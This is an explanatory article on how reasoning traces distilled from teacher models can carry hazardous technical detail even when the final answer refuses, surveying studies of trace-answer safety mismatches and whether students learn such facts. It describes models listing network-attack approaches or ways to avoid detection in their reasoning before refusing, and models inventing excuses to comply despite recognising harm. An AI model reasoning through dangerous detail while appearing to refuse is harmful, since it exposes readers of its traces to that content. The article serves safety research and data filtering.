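# Hazardous detail in the reasoning traces used to train reasoning models

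## What does it mean to train a model on another model's reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives its final answer. This reasoning is ordinary text, sometimes thousands of words long, in which the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a step, drops the approach and starts again. In trace distillation, developers collect the reasoning of a strong model, the teacher, and fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to reproduce it. This is a cheap way to make a small model good at mathematics or programming. It also creates a safety problem, because a teacher asked for something dangerous may work through dangerous technical content in its reasoning and then decline in its final answer. A developer who checks only the final answer sees a refusal and keeps the whole text for training.

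### What one training record contains

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on its reasoning model of the same name. The model writes its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and then writes the answer for the user. The text between the tags is the reasoning trace, or trace. Its length depends on the problem. DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a sum like one plus one. On a set of competition problems from 2024, it averaged 8,793 tokens and used more than 18,000 on the hardest.

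A record is one training example, made up of a prompt, a trace and a final answer. In one of the sample records that DeepSeek printed, the task is to write a small Python program that stores words and their definitions. In the trace, the model picks a data structure, checks whether "Apple" and "apple" should count as the same word, works through the example by hand, and considers what an empty string would do. The final answer gives tidy code and an explanation but doesn't mention capital letters or empty strings, so even in this harmless record the trace contains material that the answer leaves out.

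The idea predates DeepSeek. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, had a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solve problems step by step, then fine-tuned far smaller models on its solutions. On one set of arithmetic word problems, a student with 6.7 billion parameters scored 33%, compared with 5% when the same model was prompted to reason step by step without fine-tuning. They kept a solution if its final answer matched the known one, but warned that this does not ensure sound reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. They were concerned with correctness, but a filter that checks only the final answer would also miss hazardous detail in the reasoning.

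### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek's training set holds 804,745 records, about 600,000 of which are reasoning problems. For each reasoning prompt, the company sampled several responses from the teacher and kept only the correct ones. It checked some responses with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model, compare them with a reference answer. The remaining 200,000 or so records cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. For these, DeepSeek reused part of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data, and for some tasks it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before answering.

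| Domain | Records | Average tokens per record |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 |

That comes to about 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek reports filtering the reasoning data for correctness and for readability, which meant removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It lists no filter for dangerous content. Perhaps it saw little need for one, since three quarters of the records are mathematics and code.

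DeepSeek trained the teacher in two stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and a score steers it toward the better ones. Only the second stage included a reward for harmlessness, which DeepSeek computed from the entire response, including the reasoning. The reasoning traces came from a checkpoint taken after the first stage, before DeepSeek applied that reward. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students without reinforcement learning, so they never received the harmlessness reward.

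DeepSeek trained six students. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the two smallest from versions specialised in mathematics), and two from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. DeepSeek made two or three passes through the data with each. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained without a teacher for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, solved 47.0%.

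The method spread because of numbers like these. Much of the research on it now concerns which traces make the best training data. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) builds traces by refining the student's own attempts. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer and generates a new trace for it in the style of the student's model family.

### What the student learns to predict

Supervised fine-tuning typically minimises cross-entropy loss, as DeepSeek explains in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of its paper in *Nature*. For a single record this loss has a simple form. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* a trace of *m* tokens and *y* a final answer of *n* tokens. Then

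$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, z, y_{<j})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the next token given everything before it. The first sum runs over the trace and the second over the answer, with no extra weight on the answer. Training lowers the loss by making each of those tokens more probable, so the student learns to write both the trace and the answer.

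Suppose the trace has 4,000 tokens and the final answer is a 30-token refusal. The trace then makes up 99.3% of the record's 4,030 trained tokens. An answer check covers only the refusal, which is the other 0.7%.

A refusal may contribute even less to the training loss than its share of the text suggests. Refusals are formulaic, so a student soon predicts them well, and a token to which it already gives a probability of 0.99 adds only about 0.01 to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. An unusual technical term or quantity in the trace is much harder to predict, so it can contribute several hundred times as much as a word in a stock apology. Experiments are still needed to determine how much of the detail a student retains.

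A developer can choose which parts of a trace count toward the training loss. *STAR-S* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about safety rules, uses records that open with deliberately flawed reasoning and leaves that reasoning out of the loss, so the student reads it as context but isn't trained to write it. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) deletes everything between the teacher's think tags and trains the student only on the structured explanation that follows. This suits a safety classifier, which needs a short justification and a label, but not a student that is supposed to reason at length.

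### What counts as hazardous detail

Hazardous detail means specific technical information that would help someone cause serious harm, mainly through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. A trace that sets out a working procedure contains hazardous detail, but one that only notes that a request concerns a dangerous pathogen does not, because anyone could make that observation. An insult, however specific, is also excluded because it doesn't help anyone cause serious harm.

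Many safety benchmarks count things other than hazardous detail as unsafe. DeepSeek's tests of its own model included one for social bias and an in-house set with questions on marriage and family ethics. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 35 out of 100 for safety without the company's external filter. DeepSeek attributes this to poor results on intellectual property, where the model would, for instance, write out song lyrics on request. A low score of this kind is therefore very little evidence of how the model handles biology or chemistry.

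Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, point out that some responses a benchmark counts as unsafe offer minimal information, while others give detailed guidance that someone could act on. They also judged traces separately from final answers and found the traces less safe on most of their benchmarks, but one of those benchmarks counts hate speech and sexual content along with security risks. The rate of "unsafe" results is therefore at best a loose guide to how often responses or traces contain hazardous detail.

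The distinction also affects what data filtering can achieve. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) separate knowledge from propensities. Propensities such as toxicity or a readiness to attempt harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and a model learns it from a small subset of its training documents. They suspect this is why filtering worked for them on biology, while other groups that filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to attack. If they are right, it is worth checking individual records for hazardous detail.

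### Why a filtered model still needs filtered teachers

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Some developers now remove hazardous documents from that text. The usual alternative is to train the model after pretraining to refuse hazardous requests, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. This is a particular weakness for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, because a little fine-tuning can undo the refusals.

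O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtering approach by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag suspect documents, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

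Other studies report similar results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data, and accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guess baseline. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as the topic to suppress. For models of 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual tokens slowed learning of that topic about 7,000-fold, measured in compute, and the effect grew with model size. Developers of biological models also filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the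 group that includes animals and plants.

This protection depends on the model not encountering the removed material later. Trace distillation comes after pretraining, so the pretraining filter doesn't screen the teacher's text, and the teacher may well come from another company that filtered nothing. O'Brien and colleagues expected that getting good data would be the main obstacle for anyone trying to restore the knowledge, and cited a cost of over $200,000 for building WMDP and its datasets. A capable teacher that reasons through hazardous requests produces some of that data as a by-product, and the student's developer would train on it.

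In the same experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, so the risk comes from the content of the training records rather than from further training itself. The filtered models' resistance to 300 million tokens of relevant text also suggests that a small number of hazardous traces scattered through a dataset would not restore a whole field of knowledge. Those traces might still teach the particular facts they contain, and a few such facts may be the whole concern with hazardous detail.

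Text written by a teacher model can also end up in pretraining data. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it had not included them intentionally.

### Two ways to screen a record

Answer-only screening means checking only a record's final answer, then keeping or dropping the record. Whole-trace screening means checking both the trace and the answer, then keeping, changing or dropping the record.

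Suppose a bakery wants no model to learn the secret recipe for its ginger loaf, which stands in here for hazardous detail. The prompt asks how to make the loaf. The teacher model's trace includes a statement that the recipe is secret, followed by a reconstruction of it (340 grams of rye flour, treacle warmed to 60 degrees, fifty minutes in a low oven, a night wrapped in cloth) and then a conclusion that the model should decline. The final answer is a one-sentence apology that doesn't include the recipe.

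This record passes answer-only screening, and a developer collecting examples of good refusals might seek it out. It fails whole-trace screening because the trace contains all the quantities and times, which the student would learn to predict token by token. If the trace had contained only a note that the bakery keeps this recipe secret and that the right course is to decline, the record would pass both checks. The topic and final answer would be the same, so a developer could distinguish the two records only by checking the trace.

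*ThinkSafe* (2026) comes close to whole-trace screening in practice. The student model responds to harmful prompts with an added instruction that steers it toward refusal. A guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, then reviews the responses, and only the traces it labels safe enter the training set. But "unsafe" is again a broad category. A guard model built to catch abuse and sexual content as well as weapons could reject a trace for an insult and still miss a hazardous technical passage written in neutral, textbook prose.

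## How often, and why, does the reasoning contain hazardous detail when the answer refuses?

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a direct count by scoring the traces and final answers of two DeepSeek models separately, though their "unsafe" label covers much more than hazardous detail. Their scores imply that at least 43% of DeepSeek-R1's safe answers to disguised requests came with an unsafe trace, as did at least 6% of its safe answers to a broader set of harmful requests. Figures for newer models range from a few hundredths of a percent to about a quarter of all responses, largely because the studies count different things.

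### Separate scores for traces and answers

Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and its 70-billion-parameter student on four benchmarks. AirBench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, which its makers took from government regulations and company policies. The MITRE set has 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The Code Interpreter set has 500 prompts that try to get a model to write or run malicious code. WildGuard supplied 810 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request so that the model won't refuse it.

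Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge the final answer and then, separately, the trace, using the same instructions for both. For AirBench and the two cyberattack sets, a text counted as safe only if it contained no information that would help with the malicious request.

| Benchmark | Model | Safe answers | Safe traces | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
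| AirBench | DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 48.5% | 3.1 | 6% |
| AirBench | 70B student | 46.0% | 40.4% | 5.6 | 12% |
| MITRE | DeepSeek-R1 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6 | 35% |
| MITRE | 70B student | 22.3% | 20.2% | 2.1 | 9% |
| Code Interpreter | DeepSeek-R1 | 49.6% | 38.9% | 10.7 | 22% |
| Code Interpreter | 70B student | 43.2% | 35.0% | 8.2 | 19% |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-R1 | 33.2% | 18.9% | 14.3 | 43% |
| WildGuard | 70B student | 28.7% | 15.3% | 13.4 | 47% |

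The traces scored lower than the answers in all eight comparisons. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, and the last is more useful to a developer who screens only answers.

### From two rates to a minimum

Each published rate is an average over a whole benchmark, so the pair doesn't directly give the number of records with a safe answer and an unsafe trace. It does limit that number. Let *a* be the share of records with a safe answer and *t* the share with a safe trace. Let *h* be the share with a safe answer and an unsafe trace (the hidden cases), and *r* the share with the reverse, an unsafe answer after a safe trace. Records that are safe in both places count towards *a* and *t* alike, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

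$$a - t = h - r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = (a - t) + r \;\ge\; a - t$$

On WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 gave about 269 safe answers but wrote only about 153 safe traces. Even if every safe trace led to a safe answer, at least 116 of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace. That is 14.3% of all records and 43% of those that an answer-only filter would keep. On AirBench, the same calculation gives 3.1% of all records and 6% of those kept. The 35% for MITRE is weak evidence because it is based on about 28 safe answers.

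The true share could be much higher. It equals the minimum only if a safe trace never leads to an unsafe answer, and the WildGuard rates are consistent with all 269 safe answers having unsafe traces.

In a separate jailbreak test, Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 73.93% for DeepSeek-R1 on WildGuard, which would leave about 26% of answers safe instead of 33.2%. Using 26%, the minimum drops to about 7 points, or 27% of the safe answers. The 33.2% is probably the right figure to use here because it comes from the same comparison as the trace score, but the discrepancy makes the 43% less certain.

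### What "unsafe" covers

When Zhou and colleagues read the mismatched responses, they found two main types. In the more serious type, the trace contains real help, but the model then refuses. When asked how to break into the computer network of an international organisation, the model listed several ways to attack it in its trace, then noted that this was illegal and unethical, and answered with a one-line apology.

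In the milder type, the trace contains related information that doesn't solve the user's problem. In one example, a user asked how to reword academic articles so that plagiarism checkers miss them. The model's trace mentioned the risk early and focused on legitimate paraphrasing, and its final answer explained how to cite sources properly. So some answers counted as safe in these results aren't refusals, and some traces labeled unsafe may be close to harmless.

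Only traces that give real help could contain hazardous detail, and Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of the mismatches give such help. Even the network example is borderline, because it names general approaches that an introductory security course would also cover and falls short of a working procedure.

Length alone may also explain some of the gap. Under a rule that counts a text as unsafe if it contains any helpful information, a trace of several thousand tokens has far more chances to fail than a one-sentence refusal does.

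For these reasons, the 43% can't be read as a rate of hazardous detail. It is a minimum for a broader category, so the rate of hazardous detail alone could be higher or lower than 43%. The figure does show that a safe answer is poor evidence of a safe trace, at least for this teacher and for disguised requests. The MITRE and Code Interpreter sets are the most relevant to hazardous detail because both concern cyberattacks. Zhou and colleagues give no separate trace scores for biology or chemistry.

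### Measurements on newer models

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat, but it is much larger and reports far lower numbers. Li and colleagues ran 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. They had two language models score every trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, then averaged the two scores. They defined a "leak" as a trace that scores at least 4 on at least one principle, followed by an answer that scores below 4 on all of them, and an "escape" as the reverse.

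| Model | Leaks | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |

For DeepSeek-R1, 0.06% is about 25 of 41,000 prompts, compared with at least 14.3% on WildGuard in the older study. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the measurement. Li and colleagues counted only severe violations, whereas GPT-4o, in the older study, marked down any helpful information. Every model also responded harmlessly to a great many of Li and colleagues' prompts, partly because one source is a log of ordinary chatbot conversations. Finally, their percentages are shares of all prompts. The share of refusals that follow a severe trace would be higher, perhaps much higher,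 but they don't report it.

Not all of the paper's severe cases involve hazardous detail either. Its twenty principles include cybersecurity and dual-use research, but the gap between traces and answers was clearest for legal compliance, and the highest scores overall were for misinformation. One leak printed in the paper does fit the pattern closely. When asked about poisoning someone, GLM-Z1-9B worked through practical considerations in its trace, including how to avoid detection, then refused and suggested a crisis line.

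Li and colleagues counted leaks and escapes separately, so their results also show how much the subtraction can underestimate leaks. With only the overall rates for traces and answers, the subtraction would have given a minimum of about 0.03% for DeepSeek-R1, half the true figure. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, it would have given a negative number, although 1.57% of that model's responses were leaks.

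*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a trace and its answer disagree about safety, counting both unsafe traces with safe answers and safe traces with unsafe answers. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the disagreement rate was 5.75% for Google's Gemma 4 with 8 billion parameters, zero for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and 23.6% and 26.2% for two older models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled models' rates are hard to interpret because about 40% or more of their answers were unsafe, so many of the disagreements may be safe traces with unsafe answers.

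Gemma 4's results are more informative because only about 2 of its 313 answers were unsafe. The trace and the answer differed in safety in 18 responses, so at least 16 of the roughly 311 safe answers (about 5%) followed an unsafe trace.

Even this probably misses the cases that matter most for distillation. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues counted a trace as safe if it contained even one sentence that recognised the harmful intent and used it to refuse, stop or redirect. The bakery trace, which reconstructs the secret recipe and then concludes that the model should decline, would count as safe. Their metric suits their question, which was whether the reasoning and the answer agree, but a developer needs to know whether the trace also contains hazardous detail.

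Leaks of private data are a useful parallel because a leaked record is easier to recognise than a "harmful" passage. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four model families on protected personal records. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the trace but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked a record in its answers, but 50% of its replies exposed one in either the trace or the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. These rates don't carry over to hazardous detail, because the records were already in the models' input, whereas a teacher model has to supply hazardous detail from its own knowledge.

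*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging traces, includes one in which Qwen3-8B sets out ways around a drug test and then refuses. More broadly, *Reasoning That Leaks, Fine-Tuning That Amplifies* (2026) found that reasoning was frequently more harmful and actionable than the answer, even when the answer was a refusal. Many safety audits would miss this. For example, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from and reported a fall in safety score from 80% to 20%, but it graded only final outputs, because those are what users see.

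### Rewards that act on the answer

One explanation is that training mostly targets the answer. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the answer, a refusal that follows a hazardous trace gets the same reward as an identical refusal that follows a safe one. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues argue that the reward usually works this way and that this causes the mismatch between trace and answer.

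To look for evidence inside the models, the researchers compared internal states on pairs of prompts, one benign and one harmful, just before the trace began and just before the answer began. In the deeper layers, the states for the two prompts differed much more before the answer than before the trace, so the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests more sharply when it was about to answer.

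That fits the explanation, but it would probably happen even if the explanation were wrong. By the time a model starts its answer, it has also processed its own trace, which is very different for harmful and benign prompts. Also, two of the three models in the comparison were trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. An answer-only reward can't have shaped those two directly, although they could have picked up its effects from that text.

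The teacher's harmlessness reward already covered its reasoning, yet its traces still scored below its answers on all four benchmarks. Such a reward might not be enough because, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAVeR²*, a single safety score for the trace and answer together is coarse, and a model can learn to satisfy it without becoming safer. Their method splits the reward into four parts, which cover whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether both trace and answer are free of malicious content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer gives useful advice.

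A more direct test would be to change the reward and see whether the traces change. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues trained models with a reward for safety-aware reasoning as well as safe answers, and found far fewer mismatches afterwards. But they also changed the training examples, half of which began with misleading reasoning that the model had to recover from. The result shows that training can reduce the mismatch, but not that the original reward caused it.

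### When the model settles on a refusal

An ordinary chat model has to refuse in its first few words or not at all. Zhou and colleagues observed that in DeepSeek-R1, the trace usually determines whether the model refuses. The model refuses if the trace identifies the request as unsafe and complies if the trace never raises the question of safety. On this account, a trace can contain hazardous detail even when the answer refuses, because the model starts on the task before it has settled on refusing.

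In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether the trace affects whether a model refuses. They took 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and had four models write five traces for each. They then sampled five answers from every trace. Holding the trace fixed removed much of the variation between answers to the same prompt in all four models, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

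They then looked for the point in a trace that determines whether the model complies or refuses, by cutting traces off after each sentence and having the model finish them again. They used only prompts for which different traces had led to opposite outcomes. In an 8-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually determined whether the model complied, and sometimes the first sentence alone did. For one request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when traces opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" do it, and 0.00 when they opened with "someone is asking me how to" do it. The same openings had similar effects on another student of DeepSeek-R1, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13, perhaps because both students had learned the association from DeepSeek-R1.

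GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually on whether to refuse, yet in the measurements above it has among the fewest hazardous traces. If late decisions were the main cause of such traces, it should have more of them than the DeepSeek students. OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies, so before it decides, it may write about the policy rather than the task. What a model writes before it decides seems to matter at least as much as how long it takes to decide.

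A later study casts more doubt on the idea that a model weighs up a request as it writes. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its trace. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across four models. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

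Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and sampled several answers from each shortened trace. After the first 20% of a trace, the answers usually agreed, and the rest of the trace rarely changed the outcome. The text of many traces switched between refusing and complying, but about 74% of those switches happened when the outcome was already nearly certain.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The outcome can be predictable for most prompts and still depend on the trace for some, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts of the second kind for their sentence-level test. Both studies found that the outcome is often settled early.

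Early settling is a problem for distillation because the hazardous detail in a refused record may have been written after the model had already settled on refusing. If a model settles on refusal 800 tokens into a 4,000-token trace, it still writes another 3,200, and any procedure in those tokens did not help it reach the refusal. Ri and colleagues graded only the final answers, though, so they don't show how often those later tokens contain anything dangerous.

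### Recognising harm without stopping

Models often write out dangerous material even after noticing the danger. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied reasoning models whose developers had trained them on harmless mathematics, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 60% to 95% for the reasoning versions. For 20% to 60% of the reasoning versions' harmful answers, the trace contained an argument for going ahead that the user had never offered, such as that the user might be a security professional or that the scenario was hypothetical.

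In more than 85% of these cases, the trace also contained a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models whether the requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. So the models could still identify harmful requests after training, but doing so had less effect on what they did next. Yong and Bach also searched the 1,000 examples used to train one family of models for phrases typical of the excuses and found none, so the excuses weren't copied from that data.

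These cases all end in harmful answers, so answer-only screening with a reliable judge would catch them. But the same kind of excuse can also appear in a trace that ends in a refusal. In the network example from Zhou and colleagues, the model lists its lines of attack, then remarks that this is just a hypothetical exercise, and only then declines. Yong and Bach also found that an excuse lowers a measure of how harmful the request seems to the model internally, and that artificially raising that measure brings refusals back. A guess that fits the examples is that something similar may happen without intervention late in a trace, so that the model refuses after it has already written out detailed assistance.

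*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) describes another way a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse, and applied it at each point in the trace. In several poorly protected models, including models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the predicted likelihood of refusal rose and stayed high for most of the trace. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning, and the model complied. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Switching off 3% of these heads cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

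In this opposite mismatch, the trace shows signs of refusal but the answer complies. In the formula above, each safe trace with an unsafe answer raises the number of hidden cases further above the minimum. Some of the traces that Yin and colleagues describe are probably of this kind, although a high refusal score inside the model doesn't guarantee that the text it was writing at the time was safe.

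Their result also suggests that a model can have a strong internal inclination to refuse through most of a long trace and still keep reasoning. Refusal training may teach a model how to begin an answer to a harmful request without teaching it to stop working on the request.

### Hazardous traces on harmless questions

The prompts discussed so far were chosen because they were harmful or looked harmful, but a teacher can also write hazardous detail in response to a legitimate question. *More Sail than Ballast*, a 2026 ICML paper, calls this "unintended elicitation" and describes it as common across current reasoning models. In its example, the user asks for the kind of chemical background on a chemical weapon that an encyclopedia covers, and the trace goes into how to synthesise the substance without any sign that the model recognises the risk. A model that is good at working through the details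 of a topic will do so with a hazardous one too, and the paper attributes the problem to this strength at multi-step reasoning.

Here the cause is that the model fails to recognise the danger, whereas in self-jailbreaking it usually notes the harm and continues anyway. The prompt gives it little reason to be careful. The right response is a helpful answer that leaves out the dangerous part, rather than a refusal.

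In the bakery analogy, a user asks why ginger loaves keep so well. The answer explains that sugar and treacle hold moisture, but the trace contains the secret recipe, down to the oven time, because the model worked it out while checking its explanation. A filter that removes harmful prompts keeps this record because the question is innocent, and screening only the answers keeps it too. A developer who checked refusals with special care would also miss it, because the answer isn't a refusal.

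How much each route matters depends on the prompts the developer gives the teacher model. Some developers build safety training sets by giving a strong model harmful prompts and keeping its reasoning along with the refusals. Rates like those on AirBench or WildGuard are relevant to the whole of such a set, because every prompt in it is harmful. DeepSeek's own training set probably contains few such prompts, and any hazardous detail in it more likely comes from ordinary technical questions, such as those in its science and engineering records. A developer would have to measure the traces from those questions directly, because rates from harmful prompts reveal very little about them.

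## Does the student learn the technical detail in the reasoning?

The student probably learns a technical detail if the same detail appears in enough traces. A direct test would train students on refusals whose traces contain specific facts, then question the students about those facts. None of the studies cited here did that. The closest ones used traces that contained facts but ended in ordinary answers rather than refusals, and the students could often state those facts afterwards.

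The argument for expecting the same from refusals has three steps. First, fine-tuning makes every token of the trace more probable, including the tokens that state a fact. Second, with enough repetition, the fact ends up in the student's weights. Third, the student can then produce it in reply to other prompts. The first step follows from the loss function, provided the loss includes the trace. The second could fail if the student sees the fact too rarely to store it. The third could fail if the student stores the fact only as part of one memorised passage and cannot recall it when asked in different words.

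### A made-up equation in the traces

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) wanted to give the owner of a teacher model a way to prove that someone had distilled it without permission. They had another model rewrite a teacher's traces for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In 10% of the traces, the rewriting model inserted an arbitrary equation, "x137 = 666", while keeping the logical steps and the final answer. They then fine-tuned students on the resulting traces, prompted them with the left side of the equation, and checked whether they supplied the right side.

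Each student went through 100 trials. With five prompts per trial, the test detected the equation in every trial for Llama-3.1-8B, in 98% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and in 55% for Llama-3.2-3B. With twenty prompts, it detected the equation in at least 99% of trials for all three. The test gave false positives in at most 2% of trials on models that had not trained on the traces.

The word problems have nothing to do with x137, so the students must have learned the equation from the traces. The surrounding text doesn't seem to have mattered much, because the equation became easier to detect when Ma and colleagues ran the traces through a paraphrasing program before training. Students also learned more meaningful statements. Those whose traces named a Canada goose as their teacher usually gave that answer within five prompts when asked who their teacher was.

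This experiment covers all three steps of the argument, but it is an easy case. The students had one short equation to learn, and the test prompt supplied half of it. A hazardous procedure is much longer, and a user asking for it would not already know the first half.

### Facts that appear in the working

*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports a harder test. Its "facts" are entries in random tables. Each table assigns a digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and knowing one entry doesn't help a model guess another. A question names a table and gives two four-digit numbers, and the model must recall the entry for the pair of digits at each of the four positions.

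Tang and Yang taught 20 tables to an initial student and withheld five. They then made the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of that student on the withheld tables. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the teacher's accuracy on those tables from about zero to 100% in all four models they tried.

The teacher passed the facts on through chains of seven calculations, in which each result feeds into the next. It wrote out every step, but the final answer repeated only the last result, so most of the withheld entries appear only in the working. The test asked for single calculations instead of chains. After training on the teacher's text, Qwen3-4B answered 54.05% of these questions correctly and Gemma-2-2B answered 93.00%. Each answer needs four correct lookups, so if the errors are independent, Qwen3-4B got about 86% of individual lookups right.

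The paper's title seems to contradict this, but it refers to a different kind of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. The standard version of that method did teach few facts, with an average accuracy of 13.12% across the four models. Tang and Yang traced the failure to the loss. Let $P_T(v)$ and $P_\theta(v)$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token *v* at some position. There are two common ways to measure the gap between them:

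$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_\theta(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v P_\theta(v)\log\frac{P_\theta(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives 8 a very high probability as the next digit and the student gives it a very low one, the loss is large, and training pushes the student hard towards 8. The reverse version weights each token by the student's own probability, which is almost zero for 8, so training pushes the student only weakly towards it. On-policy distillation usually uses the reverse version. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward version and still trained on text generated by the student, accuracy rose to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B.

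Trace distillation is a case of the forward version. When a developer trains a student with cross-entropy on text sampled from the teacher, the expected loss equals the forward gap plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. The paper's results that apply to trace distillation are therefore the ones in which students did learn new facts.

### What a refusal at the end changes

In both of these experiments, the records ended in a normal answer. Ending a record in a refusal instead would not change the part of the loss that comes from the trace, because each term in that part depends only on the prompt and earlier trace tokens, and the answer comes later. For example, if a developer replaced the apology at the end of the ginger loaf record with the full recipe, the trace would still train the student just as strongly to produce 340 grams of rye flour.

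The refusal also has a small effect on training, and over many records it could change when the student states what it has learned. The student might plausibly copy the whole pattern, writing out the recipe in its trace and then refusing. Anyone running an open-weight model can read its traces, so the refusal would not keep the recipe from them.

A refusal also gives the student one fewer chance to learn the recipe, because the recipe appears only in the trace instead of in both the trace and the answer. This could matter for facts that appear rarely.

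### How many times must a fact appear?

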